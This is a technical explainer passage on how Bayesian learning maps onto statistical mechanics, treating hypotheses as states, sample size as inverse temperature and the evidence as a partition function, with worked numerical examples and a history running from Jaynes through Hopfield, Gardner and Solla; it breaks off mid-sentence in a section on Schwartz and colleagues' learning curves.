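# Statistical-mechanics analogies for learning: hypotheses as states, training-set size as inverse temperature, and the partition function of generalisation

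## What do a partition function and a training set each do?

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that derives the bulk properties of matter, such as temperature and heat capacity, from probabilities over the microscopic arrangements of its parts. Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule inferred from a limited number of examples works on new ones. Some central formulas in the two fields coincide. After n examples, the probabilities a Bayesian learner assigns to its candidate rules have the same form as the probabilities of a physical system's states at inverse temperature n. Researchers use this correspondence to calculate how a learner's errors shrink as data accumulate and to explain why they sometimes drop suddenly.

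### A physical system in a heat bath

A state is a full description of a system at one instant, such as the shape of a whole protein chain or the direction of every magnetic spin in a crystal. Each state has an energy. Nobody can track the state of 10²³ particles, so physicists assign a probability to each state. Wang's *Inference and statistical physics* treats this use of probabilities as what separates statistical physics from ordinary mechanics.

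If a system is isolated and has settled into equilibrium, statistical mechanics gives the same probability to every state within its reach. Most systems are not isolated. A glass of water trades energy with the room, and the room is so much larger that its temperature does not change. Physicists call such an environment a heat bath. The derivation in the University of Cambridge's *The Fundamentals of Statistical Mechanics* treats system and bath together as one isolated whole, so that every joint state is equally likely. When the system sits in a state of energy E, the bath has E less to distribute among its own particles, and fewer ways of distributing it. As long as E is tiny beside the energy of the bath, the logarithm of the number of ways falls in proportion to E. The number itself therefore falls by a factor exp(−βE), and the probability of a state s is

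p(s) = exp(−βE(s)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−βE(s)), summed over all states.

This is the Boltzmann distribution. The constant β is the inverse temperature, 1/T with T in units of energy, and the formula depends on the bath only through β. The weight exp(−βE) is the Boltzmann factor. A state one unit of energy above another is 0.37 times as probable at β = 1 and about 1/22,000 as probable at β = 10.

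The partition function, Z, is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It also gives the average energy, which is minus the first derivative of ln Z with respect to β, and the variance of the energy, which is the second derivative. Heat capacity, the energy absorbed per degree of warming, is β² times that variance, so matter absorbs most heat where its energy fluctuates strongly.

*The main formulae in statistical thermal physics* (Steane, 2026) defines the partition function, Z, as a sum over states, which differs from a sum over energies because many states can share one energy. The density of states, Ω(E), is the number of states with energy E. If each of 20 spins adds one unit of energy when it points up, one arrangement has energy 0, 20 have energy 1, 190 have energy 2, and 184,756 have energy 10. Grouping the states by energy gives Z = Σ Ω(E) exp(−βE), where Ω(E) usually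 rises steeply with energy while the Boltzmann factor, exp(−βE), falls.

For example, a system with one state at energy 0 and 1,000 states at energy 1 has the partition function Z = 1 + 1,000 exp(−β). The single state has the same weight as the other 1,000 combined when 1,000 exp(−β) = 1, or β = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9.

| Inverse temperature β | Probability of the one state at energy 0 | Probability of the 1,000 states together |
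|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 87.1% |
| 6.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| 12 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

At β = 3, the state at energy 0 is 20 times as probable as any other single state, but the system is almost never in it because there are so many other states. When the system is cold enough, it is mostly in the energy-0 state despite their number.

Entropy allows the number of states to be compared with energy. A single energy level has entropy S = ln Ω(E) and free energy E − T ln Ω(E), and the level with the lower free energy has the greater weight. Here the lone state has free energy 0 and the crowd has 1 − 6.9T, which is negative above T = 0.145 and positive below it. The whole system has entropy S = −Σ p ln p and free energy F = ⟨E⟩ − TS = −T ln Z, where ⟨E⟩ is the average energy. At T = 0.145, Z is 2, so −T ln Z is −0.145 × ln 2, or −0.10. The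 average energy is 0.5 and the entropy is 4.15, so ⟨E⟩ − TS is 0.5 − 0.145 × 4.15, which is also −0.10.

The same sum applies to protein folding. Badasyan, Valant and colleagues (2020), in *The finite size effects and the two-state paradigm of protein folding*, give the folded shape energy 0 and a single state, and the unfolded chain energy E and g states. The two weights are equal at T = E/ln g, and the change from folded to unfolded happens over a temperature range of 4E/(ln g)². With g = 1,000, that range is more than half the transition temperature, so the change is gradual. The range is narrower for longer chains. If each of N units in the chain has Q possible orientations, one of them native, then g is (Q − 1)^N and E grows in proportion to N. The transition temperature then does not depend on N, while the width shrinks as 1/N. For Q = 3, the width is about 19% of the transition temperature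 for a chain of 30 units and 6% for one of 100.

Badasyan and colleagues compared this scaling with earlier data on proteins of different lengths and found an exponent of 0.92, where the two-state model requires 1. That is good agreement for such a crude model, which assumes that no chain is half-folded. They conclude that folding is a true phase transition in a finite system. The protein-calorimetry study *pH-Dependent Stability and Cooperativity of Protein Unfolding from Differential Scanning Calorimetry* rejects that term because a chain of tens to hundreds of units has a broad peak in its heat capacity and no singularity. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, since both sides accept that the measured change has a finite width.

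Having many high-energy states is not enough to make a system change abruptly with temperature. The 20 spins have very many states at energy 10, but they also have states at every energy level below it, and they pass through all of them as they cool. The average fraction of spins pointing up is 1/(exp(β) + 1), which varies smoothly and has no special temperature. Adding more spins makes the bump in the heat capacity taller but not narrower. The protein model changes abruptly because it has no states between its two energy levels.

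Cooling shifts probability towards the ground state, the state of lowest energy. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, explains that as β goes to zero, energy becomes irrelevant and every state is equally probable, while as β goes to infinity, only the ground state remains. These limits describe equilibrium, which a real system needs time to reach. Rapid cooling can leave a material in a glassy arrangement with energy well above that of the ground state. Wang describes the same failure in simulated annealing, a search method that imitates cooling on a computer. The method always accepts a random step to a better state, and accepts a step to a worse one with a probability that shrinks as the temperature falls. If the temperature falls too fast, the search can get stuck in a poor state.

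### A learner with a finite set of examples

A learner starts from a hypothesis class, the set of candidate rules it can choose from. Suppose a source picks whole numbers from 1 to 100 independently at random and labels each one "yes" if it is 40 or more and "no" otherwise. The learner knows that the rule is a threshold but not where the threshold lies, so its class has 100 hypotheses. Its training set is the four examples it receives, 12 and 33 labelled "no" and 55 and 71 labelled "yes".

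A loss function scores each prediction; the simplest gives 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Training error is the average loss on the examples seen. Generalisation error is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. All 22 thresholds from 34 to 55 have a training error of zero, so the four examples give no reason to prefer one over another. Their generalisation errors range from zero for the threshold at 40 to 15% for the one at 55, which mislabels the numbers from 40 to 54.

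The learner can compute its training error but can only estimate its generalisation error, because it does not know the source of the data. A theorist who invents the source can compute both. Biehl does this for the perceptron, a simple neural network that labels an input according to which side of a plane it falls on. One perceptron, the teacher, supplies the correct labels, and another, the student, is trained to match them. If the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the generalisation error is the angle between the two networks' weight vectors divided by 180 degrees, so a student 18 degrees from its teacher mislabels one input in ten.

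Training error is an unbiased estimate of generalisation error for a hypothesis that the learner picked before seeing any data. If the learner picked the hypothesis because of its low training error, the estimate is too optimistic, and the bias grows with the number of candidates. For example, if 1,000 useless rules label inputs by coin flips, each has one chance in 1,024 of a perfect score on ten examples, but the chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score is about 62%. On 30 examples, that chance falls to about one in a million. Overfitting is selecting a rule that matches the accidents of the training set.

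*Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (Grant, Nestler and colleagues, 2022) works out the case of a linear rule whose outputs carry random noise. As the learner becomes less tolerant of training errors, both training error and generalisation error fall at first. Once the tolerance drops below the actual noise level, the learner starts to fit the noise, so training error continues to fall while generalisation error rises.

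A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every hypothesis, whereas many methods return only one with the lowest training error. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before any data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed labels if that hypothesis were true, and because the examples are independent, it is a product with one factor per example. The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of that product over all hypotheses so that the posterior probabilities add up to one. This sum is called the evidence, and it is the overall probability the learner assigned to the observed labels before seeing them.

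In the threshold problem, let each hypothesis have a prior of 1/100. The likelihood is 1 for the 22 thresholds that fit the examples and 0 for the rest, so the evidence is 0.22 and the posterior is 1/22 for each of those 22. Grant and colleagues picture each example as a mask that covers the hypotheses it contradicts, so the share of the prior left uncovered never grows as examples are added.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the learner's posterior q has moved from its prior p. It is Σ q ln(q/p), which is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. Here it is ln(100/22), about 1.5, the logarithm of the factor by which the examples narrowed the set of hypotheses. Grant and colleagues interpret it as the information gained, and say it grows steadily with the size of the training set. With noiseless labels this is true for every sequence of examples, but with noisy labels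 it is true only on average, because one contrary example can move the posterior back towards the prior.

Noise also softens the mask, so a hypothesis that disagrees with an example keeps some probability. Suppose the source flips one label in ten at random and the learner knows this. Each example multiplies a hypothesis's likelihood by 0.9 if they agree and by 0.1 if they disagree, so each disagreement makes the likelihood nine times smaller than agreement would. Of the 100 thresholds, 22 disagree with none of the four examples, 37 with one and 41 with two. These groups hold 83%, 15% and 2% of the posterior.

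If the source flips four labels in ten, each disagreement divides a threshold's weight by only 1.5. Thresholds with no disagreements, one, and more than one then get 34%, 38% and 28% of the probability. Each of the 22 thresholds that fit perfectly is still more probable than any other single threshold, but the 37 with one disagreement now outweigh them as a group. The learner, like a physicist with one state at energy 0 and 1,000 at energy 1, has to work out which of very many possibilities hold most of the probability.

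## How does a learning problem become a system with energies and a temperature?

Rewriting Bayes' rule as a Boltzmann distribution takes one line of algebra and the right loss function. The right one is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to what actually happened. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.9 costs 0.105 and 0.1 costs 2.303. The likelihood of n independent examples is a product of n such probabilities, so its logarithm is minus the sum of the n losses. If Lₙ(w) is the average log loss of hypothesis w on the training set, then

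likelihood of w = exp(−n Lₙ(w)).

This is a Boltzmann factor with the training loss as energy and n as β. With p(w) for the prior, the evidence becomes

Z = Σ p(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)),

with an integral in place of the sum if the parameters vary continuously.

In the earlier threshold problem, with four examples from a source that flips one label in ten, each of the 22 thresholds that agree with every example has energy 0.105, each of the 37 with one disagreement has 0.655, and each of the 41 with two has 1.204. At β = 4, Boltzmann factors give these groups 83%, 15% and 2% of the probability, the same shares that Bayes' rule gave.

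The rewriting is exact so far, but not yet very useful. A fifth example would raise n from 4 to 5 and would also change the energy of every threshold, because Lₙ depends on the examples. A physicist who cools a crystal, by contrast, expects its energy levels to stay the same.

### Fixing the energy levels

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, get fixed energy levels by assuming that one hypothesis in the class is the true source of the data. They divide the likelihood of every hypothesis by that of the true one. The energy of a hypothesis w is then the average amount by which its log loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis on the examples seen. As the number of examples n grows, this average converges by the law of large numbers to its expected value, the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(w) from the true hypothesis to w.

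The excess loss on a real training set equals D(w) minus a fluctuation that depends on which examples turned up. Bialek and colleagues drop the fluctuation and get

Z(n) = ∫ p(w) exp(−n D(w)) dw.

Now the energies depend neither on n nor on the sample. Hypotheses with the same D get the same Boltzmann factor, so they can share one term. Let ρ(D) be the density of prior probability at divergence D from the truth. Then

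Z(n) = ∫ ρ(D) exp(−nD) dD,

which has the same form as the physicist's Z(β) = ∫ Ω(E) exp(−βE) dE. Collecting examples cools the system. The exponential favours hypotheses close to the truth, while ρ(D) favours whatever divergence most of the prior happens to sit at, and in a model with many parameters very little of it sits near D = 0. Bialek and colleagues point out that they did not have to assume anything about the learning algorithm to get here, since the form follows from the probabilities alone.

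For a coin with one unknown parameter, dropping the fluctuation is a good approximation when n is large. Suppose the truth is a fair coin and the learner starts with a uniform prior over the probability of heads. For 100 tosses the formula gives Z = 0.124, which is exactly the value, relative to the likelihood of the truth, for a learner who sees 50 heads. With 55 heads, one standard deviation above 50, the actual value is 0.204, and with 60 heads it is 0.913. In ln Z, one standard deviation adds about 0.5 and two add about 2. These additions stay the same size as n grows, so their contribution to the loss per example shrinks to zero. Bialek and colleagues warn that in richer hypothesis classes the fluctuations can be so large that the formula never becomes accurate.

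Balasubramanian (1997), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor, and Statistical Mechanics*, arrives at nearly the same expression while asking how to choose between families of models, such as one bell curve or a mixture of fifty exponentials. The true distribution need not belong to the family. If it doesn't, the lowest available D is above zero, and a large training set pulls the learner towards the family's closest approximation. He splits the energy of a hypothesis into D and a remainder that depends on the particular training set. He compares this remainder to the effect of impurities in a crystal, whose positions vary from sample to sample.

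The two papers use different names for the same approximation, which replaces the energy with its expected value before taking the exponential. Bialek and colleagues call it annealed, and Balasubramanian calls it quenched.

### Counting the rules that survive

We can also get a partition function without Bayes' rule or log loss. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues start with a finite class of yes-or-no rules that contains the true one, and a source that never mislabels examples. The learner may pick any "survivor", meaning a rule that agrees with all the examples so far.

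A rule with generalisation error ε is right on a random example with probability 1 − ε, so it survives n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Haussler and colleagues sort the class into error shells, where Q(ε) is the number of rules with error exactly ε. The expected number of survivors is

Z(n) = Σ Q(ε) (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Since (1 − ε)ⁿ equals exp(−n × energy) with energy −ln(1 − ε), this is another partition function at inverse temperature n. The energy is close to ε when ε is small. Q(ε) is a density of states in the original sense, because it counts states.

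Suppose a class has one correct rule, 20 rules with an error of 0.1 and 1,000 with an error of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Then Z(n) = 1 + 20 × 0.9ⁿ + 1,000 × 0.5ⁿ.

| Examples n | Correct rule | Expected survivors with error 0.1 | Expected survivors with error 0.5 | Z(n) | Z(n+1)/Z(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,021 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1 | 11.8 | 31.3 | 44.1 | 0.62 |
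| 10 | 1 | 6.97 | 0.98 | 8.95 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.43 | 0.001 | 3.43 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.10 | about 10⁻¹² | 1.10 | 0.99 |

Guessing rules are the largest group of survivors until about the seventh example, and nearly right rules are the largest group from then until about the 28th. At n = 10, nearly right rules make up 78% of the expected survivors and the one correct rule makes up 11%, so a learner that picks a survivor at random will probably pick a rule that is wrong one time in ten.

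The last column estimates the chance that the next answer is right. A survivor with error ε gets the next example right with probability 1 − ε, so Z(n+1) is Z(n) with each rule's contribution multiplied by that rule's chance of being right. The ratio Z(n+1)/Z(n) is therefore an average of those chances. The whole column follows from the numbers 1, 20 and 1,000. *Exhaustive Learning* (Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues, 1990) shows the same for ensembles of networks, where the learning curve depends only on how generalisation ability is distributed over the ensemble before any learning happens.

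The ratio divides one average by another, so it can differ from the learner's actual accuracy averaged over training sets. Suppose the guessing rules err independently of one another and of the other rules. If the 20 nearly right rules also fail independently, the learner's average accuracy at n = 10 is 0.87, which agrees with the table. If all 20 fail on the same tenth of the inputs, a single training example from that tenth eliminates them all, and the average accuracy is about 0.84, even though the expected counts are the same in both cases.

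Haussler and colleagues want a guarantee, so they sum only over shells above a chosen error. The chance that at least one rule from those shells survives is no greater than the expected number that survive. In the example, the chance that at least one wrong rule is left after 50 examples is at most about 10%, no matter how the rules' mistakes overlap.

The two derivations average different quantities. Bialek and colleagues average the energy and then take the exponential, whereas the counting argument averages each rule's survival, which is its Boltzmann factor. The difference is large for noiseless rules. A rule that calls an outcome impossible has infinite log loss if that outcome occurs, so any rule with an error above zero has an infinite expected loss. Averaging the energy would therefore give all 1,020 wrong rules a weight of zero after a single example, although about half of the guessing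 rules and 18 of the 20 nearly right ones survive that example. Averaging the energy is sensible only where every hypothesis allows for some noise.

### Energy as the loss on the next example

In physics the average energy is −∂ ln Z/∂β. With n in place of β, the corresponding quantity in learning is the rate at which −ln Z grows as examples arrive. The evidence for n + 1 examples divided by the evidence for the first n is, by the definition of conditional probability, the probability that the learner gave to the last one after seeing the others. Taking logarithms,

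ln Z(n) − ln Z(n+1) = log loss on example n + 1.

This holds for every data set and every prior. The average energy of the physical system corresponds to the learner's predictive loss, which is what people training a model want to know.

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, takes the expectation of both sides and finds that the expected generalisation error equals the expected increase in −ln Z from n examples to n + 1, minus the entropy of the source, which is the loss no learner can avoid. Bialek and colleagues derive the same difference from data compression. The log loss, in bits, is the length of the code word needed for the next example, and this code word gets shorter as the learner knows more.

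On real data, though, a derivative with respect to β and a difference in n are different operations. In the noiseless threshold problem, with examples at 12, 33, 55 and 71, the 22 surviving thresholds have a training loss of zero and the other 78 have an infinite one. Raising β while keeping the same four examples leaves Z at 0.22, so the average energy in the physicist's sense is zero. The learner's predictive loss is not zero, because the 22 thresholds label the numbers from 34 to 54 differently.

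The next example isn't available in advance, so leave-one-out prediction removes one of the examples already seen and measures how well the others predict it. Without the 33, the 43 thresholds from 13 to 55 all fit, so the learner would have given the label of 33 a probability of 22/43, for a loss of 0.67. Without the 55, 38 thresholds fit and the loss is 0.55. Removing the 12 or the 71 doesn't change which thresholds fit, so those two losses are zero. The average of the four losses is 0.30.

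That is a poor estimate with so few examples. If the true threshold is 40 and the numbers from 1 to 100 are equally likely, the expected loss on a fifth example is only 0.086. Leave-one-out prediction tests a learner that has seen only three examples, and here two of the four happened to be at the edges of the surviving range. With more data, the difference between n and n − 1 matters less and there are more terms to average.

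The free energy also has a predictive meaning, because −ln Z is the sum of the learner's losses when it predicts each example in turn, starting from no data. For the four examples in order, the evidence goes from 1 to 0.88, 0.67, 0.22 and 0.22, and the losses are 0.13, 0.27, 1.11 and 0. They sum to 1.51, or 0.38 per example. This average includes predictions made with little or no data, whereas the 0.30 from leave-one-out prediction describes only a learner that already has three examples.

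### The correspondence, line by line

Some correspondences between learning and statistical mechanics hold for any single training set, but others make sense only after averaging over training sets, so that the energies no longer depend on the data.

| Physical system | Learning problem | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State | Hypothesis, or one setting of the parameters | Exact |
| Impurities frozen into a material | Training set | Exact |
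| Energy of a state | Average log loss on the training set | Exact |
| Inverse temperature β | Sample size n | Exact at one n; varying n at fixed energies needs averaging |
| Boltzmann factor | Likelihood | Exact |
| Partition function | Evidence | Exact |
| Boltzmann distribution | Posterior | Exact |
| Free energy, −(1/β) ln Z | Average loss when predicting the examples in turn | Exact |
| Entropy | Minus the divergence of the posterior from the prior | Exact |
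| Energy averaged over impurities | Expected log loss, which is D plus the entropy of the source | Needs averaging |
| Density of states | Prior probability at each D | Needs averaging |
| Average energy, −∂ ln Z/∂β | Loss on the next example | Exact as a difference between n and n + 1; needs averaging as a derivative |
| Heat capacity | Learning capacity, n² times the rate at which predictive loss falls with n | Needs averaging |

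The sign in the entropy line looks odd because the entropy is measured relative to the prior. Counting the 22 surviving thresholds gives an entropy of ln 22, or 3.09, while weighting them by their prior gives ln(22/100), or −1.51. The second entropy is zero before any data, and data can only lower it.

Watanabe uses a similar mapping with a different convention. He defines energy as the total loss on the training set, which already includes the factor n, and keeps a separate β that equals 1 for ordinary Bayesian inference. At β = 1 the two conventions give identical probabilities, since n times the average loss is the total loss. They differ when β changes and the data stay fixed, and it then matters whether n or β is called the inverse temperature.

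### Who chooses the density of states?

The line people argue about is the one that matches the density of states to the prior. The number of states at each energy is a physical property of a crystal, so a physicist who uses the wrong formula for it will predict the wrong heat capacity. In a learning problem, the modeller chooses the prior. The mathematics allows a prior that puts 99% of its probability on a favourite hypothesis, and Z(n) changes accordingly.

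Watanabe's account softens the contrast. He treats the energy function of a disordered magnet as a candidate model, which a physicist guesses and then tests by comparing the calculated free energy with measurements. He says that the user of a learning machine likewise designs the model and the prior together, with no guarantee that they suit the source of the data, and tests them through the evidence and the generalisation error. But the physicist is guessing at an energy function the magnet already has, whereas a modeller can use two different priors for one problem without either being a mistake about the world. Watanabe also notes that the prior with the best evidence is in general not the one with the lowest generalisation error.

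More data do not always remove the effects of this choice. The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Maurice Bartlett showed this in 1957, in what is now called the Lindley-Bartlett paradox. Suppose 100 measurements, each with noise of standard deviation 1, have an average of 0.3. That is three standard errors from zero, which most scientists would take as decent evidence that the true value is not zero. We can compare a model that fixes the true value at zero with one that gives it a uniform prior between −R and R.

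With R = 1, the ratio of the evidences is 11 to 1 in favour of the free model. With R = 10 the evidences are almost equal, and with R = 1,000 the ratio is 89 to 1 in favour of zero. Bartlett pointed out this shift towards zero, which happens even though the measurements are the same and rule out the extra values that the wider prior admits. Lindley pointed out that the evidence also shifts in favour of zero as n grows at a fixed number of standard errors. If R = 1 and a million measurements average 0.003, which is again three standard errors from zero, the ratio is 9 to 1 in favour of zero.

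Z is sensitive to the width of a prior because a prior must add up to one, whereas the density of states Ω(E) counts states. If a physicist discovers a thousand times as many high-energy states in a crystal, the low-energy states are all still there, and Z at low temperature barely changes. If a modeller makes the prior a thousand times wider, the prior probability near the truth falls a thousandfold, and so does Z.

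One could try to count hypotheses instead, but when parameters are continuous it is unclear what to count. Balasubramanian's *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions* gives the example of a family with two parameters, x and y, that someone else describes by a radius and an angle. Suppose the parameters fill a disc of radius 1. A uniform prior over x and y gives the inner disc of radius 1/2 a probability of 1/4, while a uniform prior over radius and angle gives it 1/2, even though both priors are meant to express ignorance about the same set of distributions.

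His remedy is to count distributions that can be told apart using data. Given n examples from one of two sources, the best test mistakes one source for the other at a rate that falls roughly as exp(−nD), where D is the divergence between the sources (Stein's lemma). Two parameter settings with D below about κ/n, for some constant κ, are therefore indistinguishable in practice. Each setting is surrounded by a small region of settings indistinguishable from it, and Balasubramanian calls the size of this region the volume of indistinguishability. With d parameters, it is proportional to (κ/n)^(d/2) divided by √det J, where J is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how quickly the divergence grows as the parameters change.

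He then covers the whole parameter space with these regions and gives each the same weight. Dividing by the total number of regions cancels n and κ, leaving a prior density proportional to √det J. Statisticians already knew this as Jeffreys' prior and valued it because its predictions don't depend on how the model is parameterised.

For a coin with probability p of heads, the Fisher information J is 1/(p(1 − p)). Telling a coin with p = 0.01 from one with p = 0.02 takes about a sixteenth of the tosses needed to tell 0.50 from 0.51, so distinguishable values of p are closer together near 0 and 1. Jeffreys' prior puts 20% of its probability on values of p below 0.1 and only 6% on values between 0.45 and 0.55, while a uniform prior puts 10% on each range.

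Balasubramanian acknowledges that this construction is consistent with his principles but not derived from them. Other priors are also invariant under a change of parameters, so invariance alone does not single out Jeffreys' prior. The extra assumption is that every region of indistinguishable parameter values deserves the same weight, wherever it lies. This is reasonable for a modeller who knows nothing, but wrong for one who knows that most coins are nearly fair. The argument also requires J to be non-degenerate, meaning that every small change in the parameters changes the predictions, which is not true of models with redundant parameters.

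Jeffreys' prior has Bartlett's problem too. For the mean of a set of measurements J is constant, so the prior is uniform between −R and R, and dividing by the total puts the factor of R back into the evidence. Balasubramanian regards a preference for families that occupy less volume in the space of distributions as a legitimate part of Occam's razor, the principle of favouring simpler explanations. That is defensible if R has a real meaning in the problem, but if R was only chosen to be safely large, it is hard to see why it should determine which family is preferred.

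A later proposal, the generalised principle of indifference, gives every distinguishable model the same weight without dividing by the total, so the prior behaves like a count of states. It sets the size of the weight by requiring the entropy, averaged over training sets, to be zero whatever the truth is. For the 100 measurements, the weight is about 1.5 per unit of the unknown mean, which gives a total of 2.9 for the range from −1 to 1 and about 2,900 for the range from −1,000 to 1,000. The weight near the truth is the same in both cases, so the ratio of evidences does not depend on R once R is wide enough. The ratio is 33 to 1 in favour of the free model, and it is the same for any n if the result stays at three standard errors.

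The drawback is that the prior now depends on the sample size. More data can distinguish more models, so the weight per unit grows as √n and reaches about 147 for a million measurements. The prior can no longer represent what the learner believed before seeing the data, because the learner must know in advance how much data there will be. Someone who analyses 100 measurements and then another 100 gets a different answer from someone who analyses all 200 at once, unless the first person goes back and changes the prior.

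This rule can also select the wrong model. It selects the free model over the fixed one whenever the average is more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero. If the true value is zero, that happens 16% of the time, whether there are a hundred measurements or a million. With an ordinary fixed prior, this mistake becomes less frequent as data accumulate. The mistake does almost no harm to prediction, because with a million measurements the free model will estimate a value very close to zero anyway, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether an effect exists.

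The prior's dependence on the sample size n also complicates the analogy with statistical mechanics. A crystal's density of states stays fixed as its temperature varies, which is why differentiating −ln Z with respect to inverse temperature gives the average energy. If the prior changes with n, adding an example changes −ln Z by the loss on that example plus a term from the change in the prior. Recovering the predictive loss requires holding the prior fixed at its value for n while adding or removing the example, and only then letting it adjust.

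## Who first treated learning as a problem in statistical mechanics?

The idea came from several researchers rather than one. John Hopfield treated a neural network's memory as a kind of magnet in 1982, and Elizabeth Gardner treated the strengths of a network's connections as the states of a physical system in 1987 and 1988. In 1989 Naftali Tishby, Esther Levin and Sara Solla derived a Boltzmann distribution over trained networks, which gave a general theory of learning from examples. The best justification for deriving such a distribution is an argument about physics that predates all of this work.

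### Statistical mechanics as inference

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes asked how someone who knows only the average energy of a system should assign probabilities to its states. Many assignments fit the average. Jaynes argued for the one with the greatest entropy, since any other would assume information that the person does not have.

Suppose three states have energies 0, 1 and 2, and the average energy is 0.5. Giving the first two states 50% each fits the average but rules out the third state for no reason. The assignment with the greatest entropy is 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. Each state is 0.434 times as probable as the state with the next lower energy, so this is the Boltzmann distribution at β = 0.83. Maximising entropy at a fixed average energy always gives a Boltzmann distribution, with β chosen to produce that average.

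Physicists had usually justified the distribution with assumptions about motion, such as that a system left alone eventually visits every state it can reach. Jaynes did not need these assumptions. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a commentary from the Santa Fe Institute's press, credits him with proving that statistical mechanics can be interpreted as statistical inference. In his account, physics supplies only the list of states and their properties. The states could therefore be anything, including candidate rules.

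### Memory as a magnet

Sompolinsky (1988) traces the comparison between neural networks and magnets to William Little in 1974. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used the comparison to design a memory. His network has N neurons, each on or off, with a connection between every pair. To store a pattern, he strengthened the connection between two neurons if they were in the same state in the pattern and weakened it otherwise. Each neuron then updates at random moments, switching on if its total input from the active neurons is above a threshold and off if it is below.

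If the connection between each pair of neurons is equally strong in both directions, the network has an energy, E = −½ Σ TᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ, where Tᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between neurons i and j, and Vᵢ is 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. No update ever raises E, so the network settles in a local minimum. Hopfield pointed out that the network is mathematically the same as the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet made of up and down spins. The stored patterns are at or near minima, so a network that starts from a damaged copy of a pattern usually recovers the original. In simulations with 30 neurons and five patterns, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time when at most five neurons were wrong, and about 20% of the time when twelve were.

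Hopfield's memory can hold only a limited number of patterns. With 100 neurons, five patterns were almost always stable, but when he stored fifteen, about half decayed into something quite different. He estimated the capacity at 0.15 patterns per neuron. According to *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022), Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky formulated the model's statistical physics in 1985 and related this limit to a phase transition of spin glasses, which are magnets whose spins have random and conflicting interactions. Most AI researchers had abandoned neural networks by 1982, and Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) credits Hopfield with reviving the subject.

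Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski added a temperature and hidden neurons, which have no contact with the outside world, and called the result a Boltzmann machine. Hertz, Krogh and Palmer derive its learning rule in *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation* (1991). The rule changes the connection between two neurons in proportion to the difference between their correlation when the data fix the visible neurons and their correlation when the network runs freely.

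They also show why the hidden neurons matter. Suppose three visible neurons should produce, with equal probability, only the four patterns in which the third neuron is on exactly when the first two differ. Each neuron is on half the time and each pair agrees half the time, just as if all eight possible patterns were equally likely. Connections between the three neurons can control only these frequencies, so the network needs a hidden neuron to learn the task.

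In both models a state is a pattern of activity. Unlike the energy in models whose states are hypotheses, their energy does not measure how badly the network performs a task.

### The volume of weights that work

Gardner instead kept the patterns fixed and let the connection strengths, or weights, vary, so that a state was a whole network. If a perceptron with N weights has to give a particular yes-or-no answer to each of p patterns, each pattern rules out the part of weight space where the answer is wrong. Gardner calculated the fraction of the space that remains after all p patterns. To get the typical value for random patterns, she used the replica method, which physicists had invented for spin glasses.

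The remaining volume shrinks to zero at two patterns per weight. This limit applies to every learning rule, but Hopfield's storage rule reaches only about 0.14 patterns per neuron. The limit agrees with an older result by Thomas Cover, who counted how many ways of labelling p points a perceptron can reproduce. With 100 inputs and random labels, his formula gives a 93% chance that some setting of the weights fits 180 patterns, a 50% chance for 200 and a 9% chance for 220. The drop gets steeper as the number of inputs grows.

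In Gardner's calculation, the states are hypotheses and the patterns play the role of the frozen impurities, but the problem is still one of storage. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) notes that many of the papers that followed hers used random labels unrelated to the inputs. Generalising from such labels is impossible because there is no rule to find.

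### Counting every network

A group at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, including Solla and Hopfield, worked on generalisation. In 1987, *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization*, by Denker, Schwartz and colleagues, proposed a way to measure the information content of a learning task. Hertz and colleagues explain the idea by choosing a network's weights at random and recording which function it computes. Some functions come up often and others hardly ever. The entropy of these frequencies, in bits, is the information needed to pick out one function, and a yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit.

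For example, the class with one correct rule, 20 rules with an error of 0.1 and 1,000 with an error of 0.5 has an entropy of 10 bits if all 1,021 rules are equally likely. A learner therefore needs at least ten examples to single out a rule. But about nine rules are expected to remain after ten examples, because by then most of the remaining rules agree on most inputs, and an answer the learner could have predicted carries little information.

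Denker and colleagues also observed that a network with more resources than a task requires does not usually learn the simple, symmetric solution that a person would prefer, because there are vast numbers of other solutions. If the network is small enough, trying every setting shows what a typical solution looks like. Paolo Carnevali and Stefano Patarnello did a study of this kind in 1987 with small networks of logic gates.

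Solla's *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988) describes learning as a step-by-step reduction of a network's entropy. She worked on the contiguity problem, which concerns the runs of consecutive ones in a string of bits. When she limited the range of inputs each intermediate unit received, the network had less entropy before training and generalised better afterwards.

Schwartz and colleagues turned the counting into a formula for the whole learning curve in 1990. They describe each network by its generalisation ability g, the probability that it gives the right answer to a random input, which is one minus its generalisation error. Let ρ₀(g) be the distribution of g among networks with random weights. As in the earlier count of surviving rules, one example multiplies the expected share of networks at each g by g itself, so we divide by the new total:

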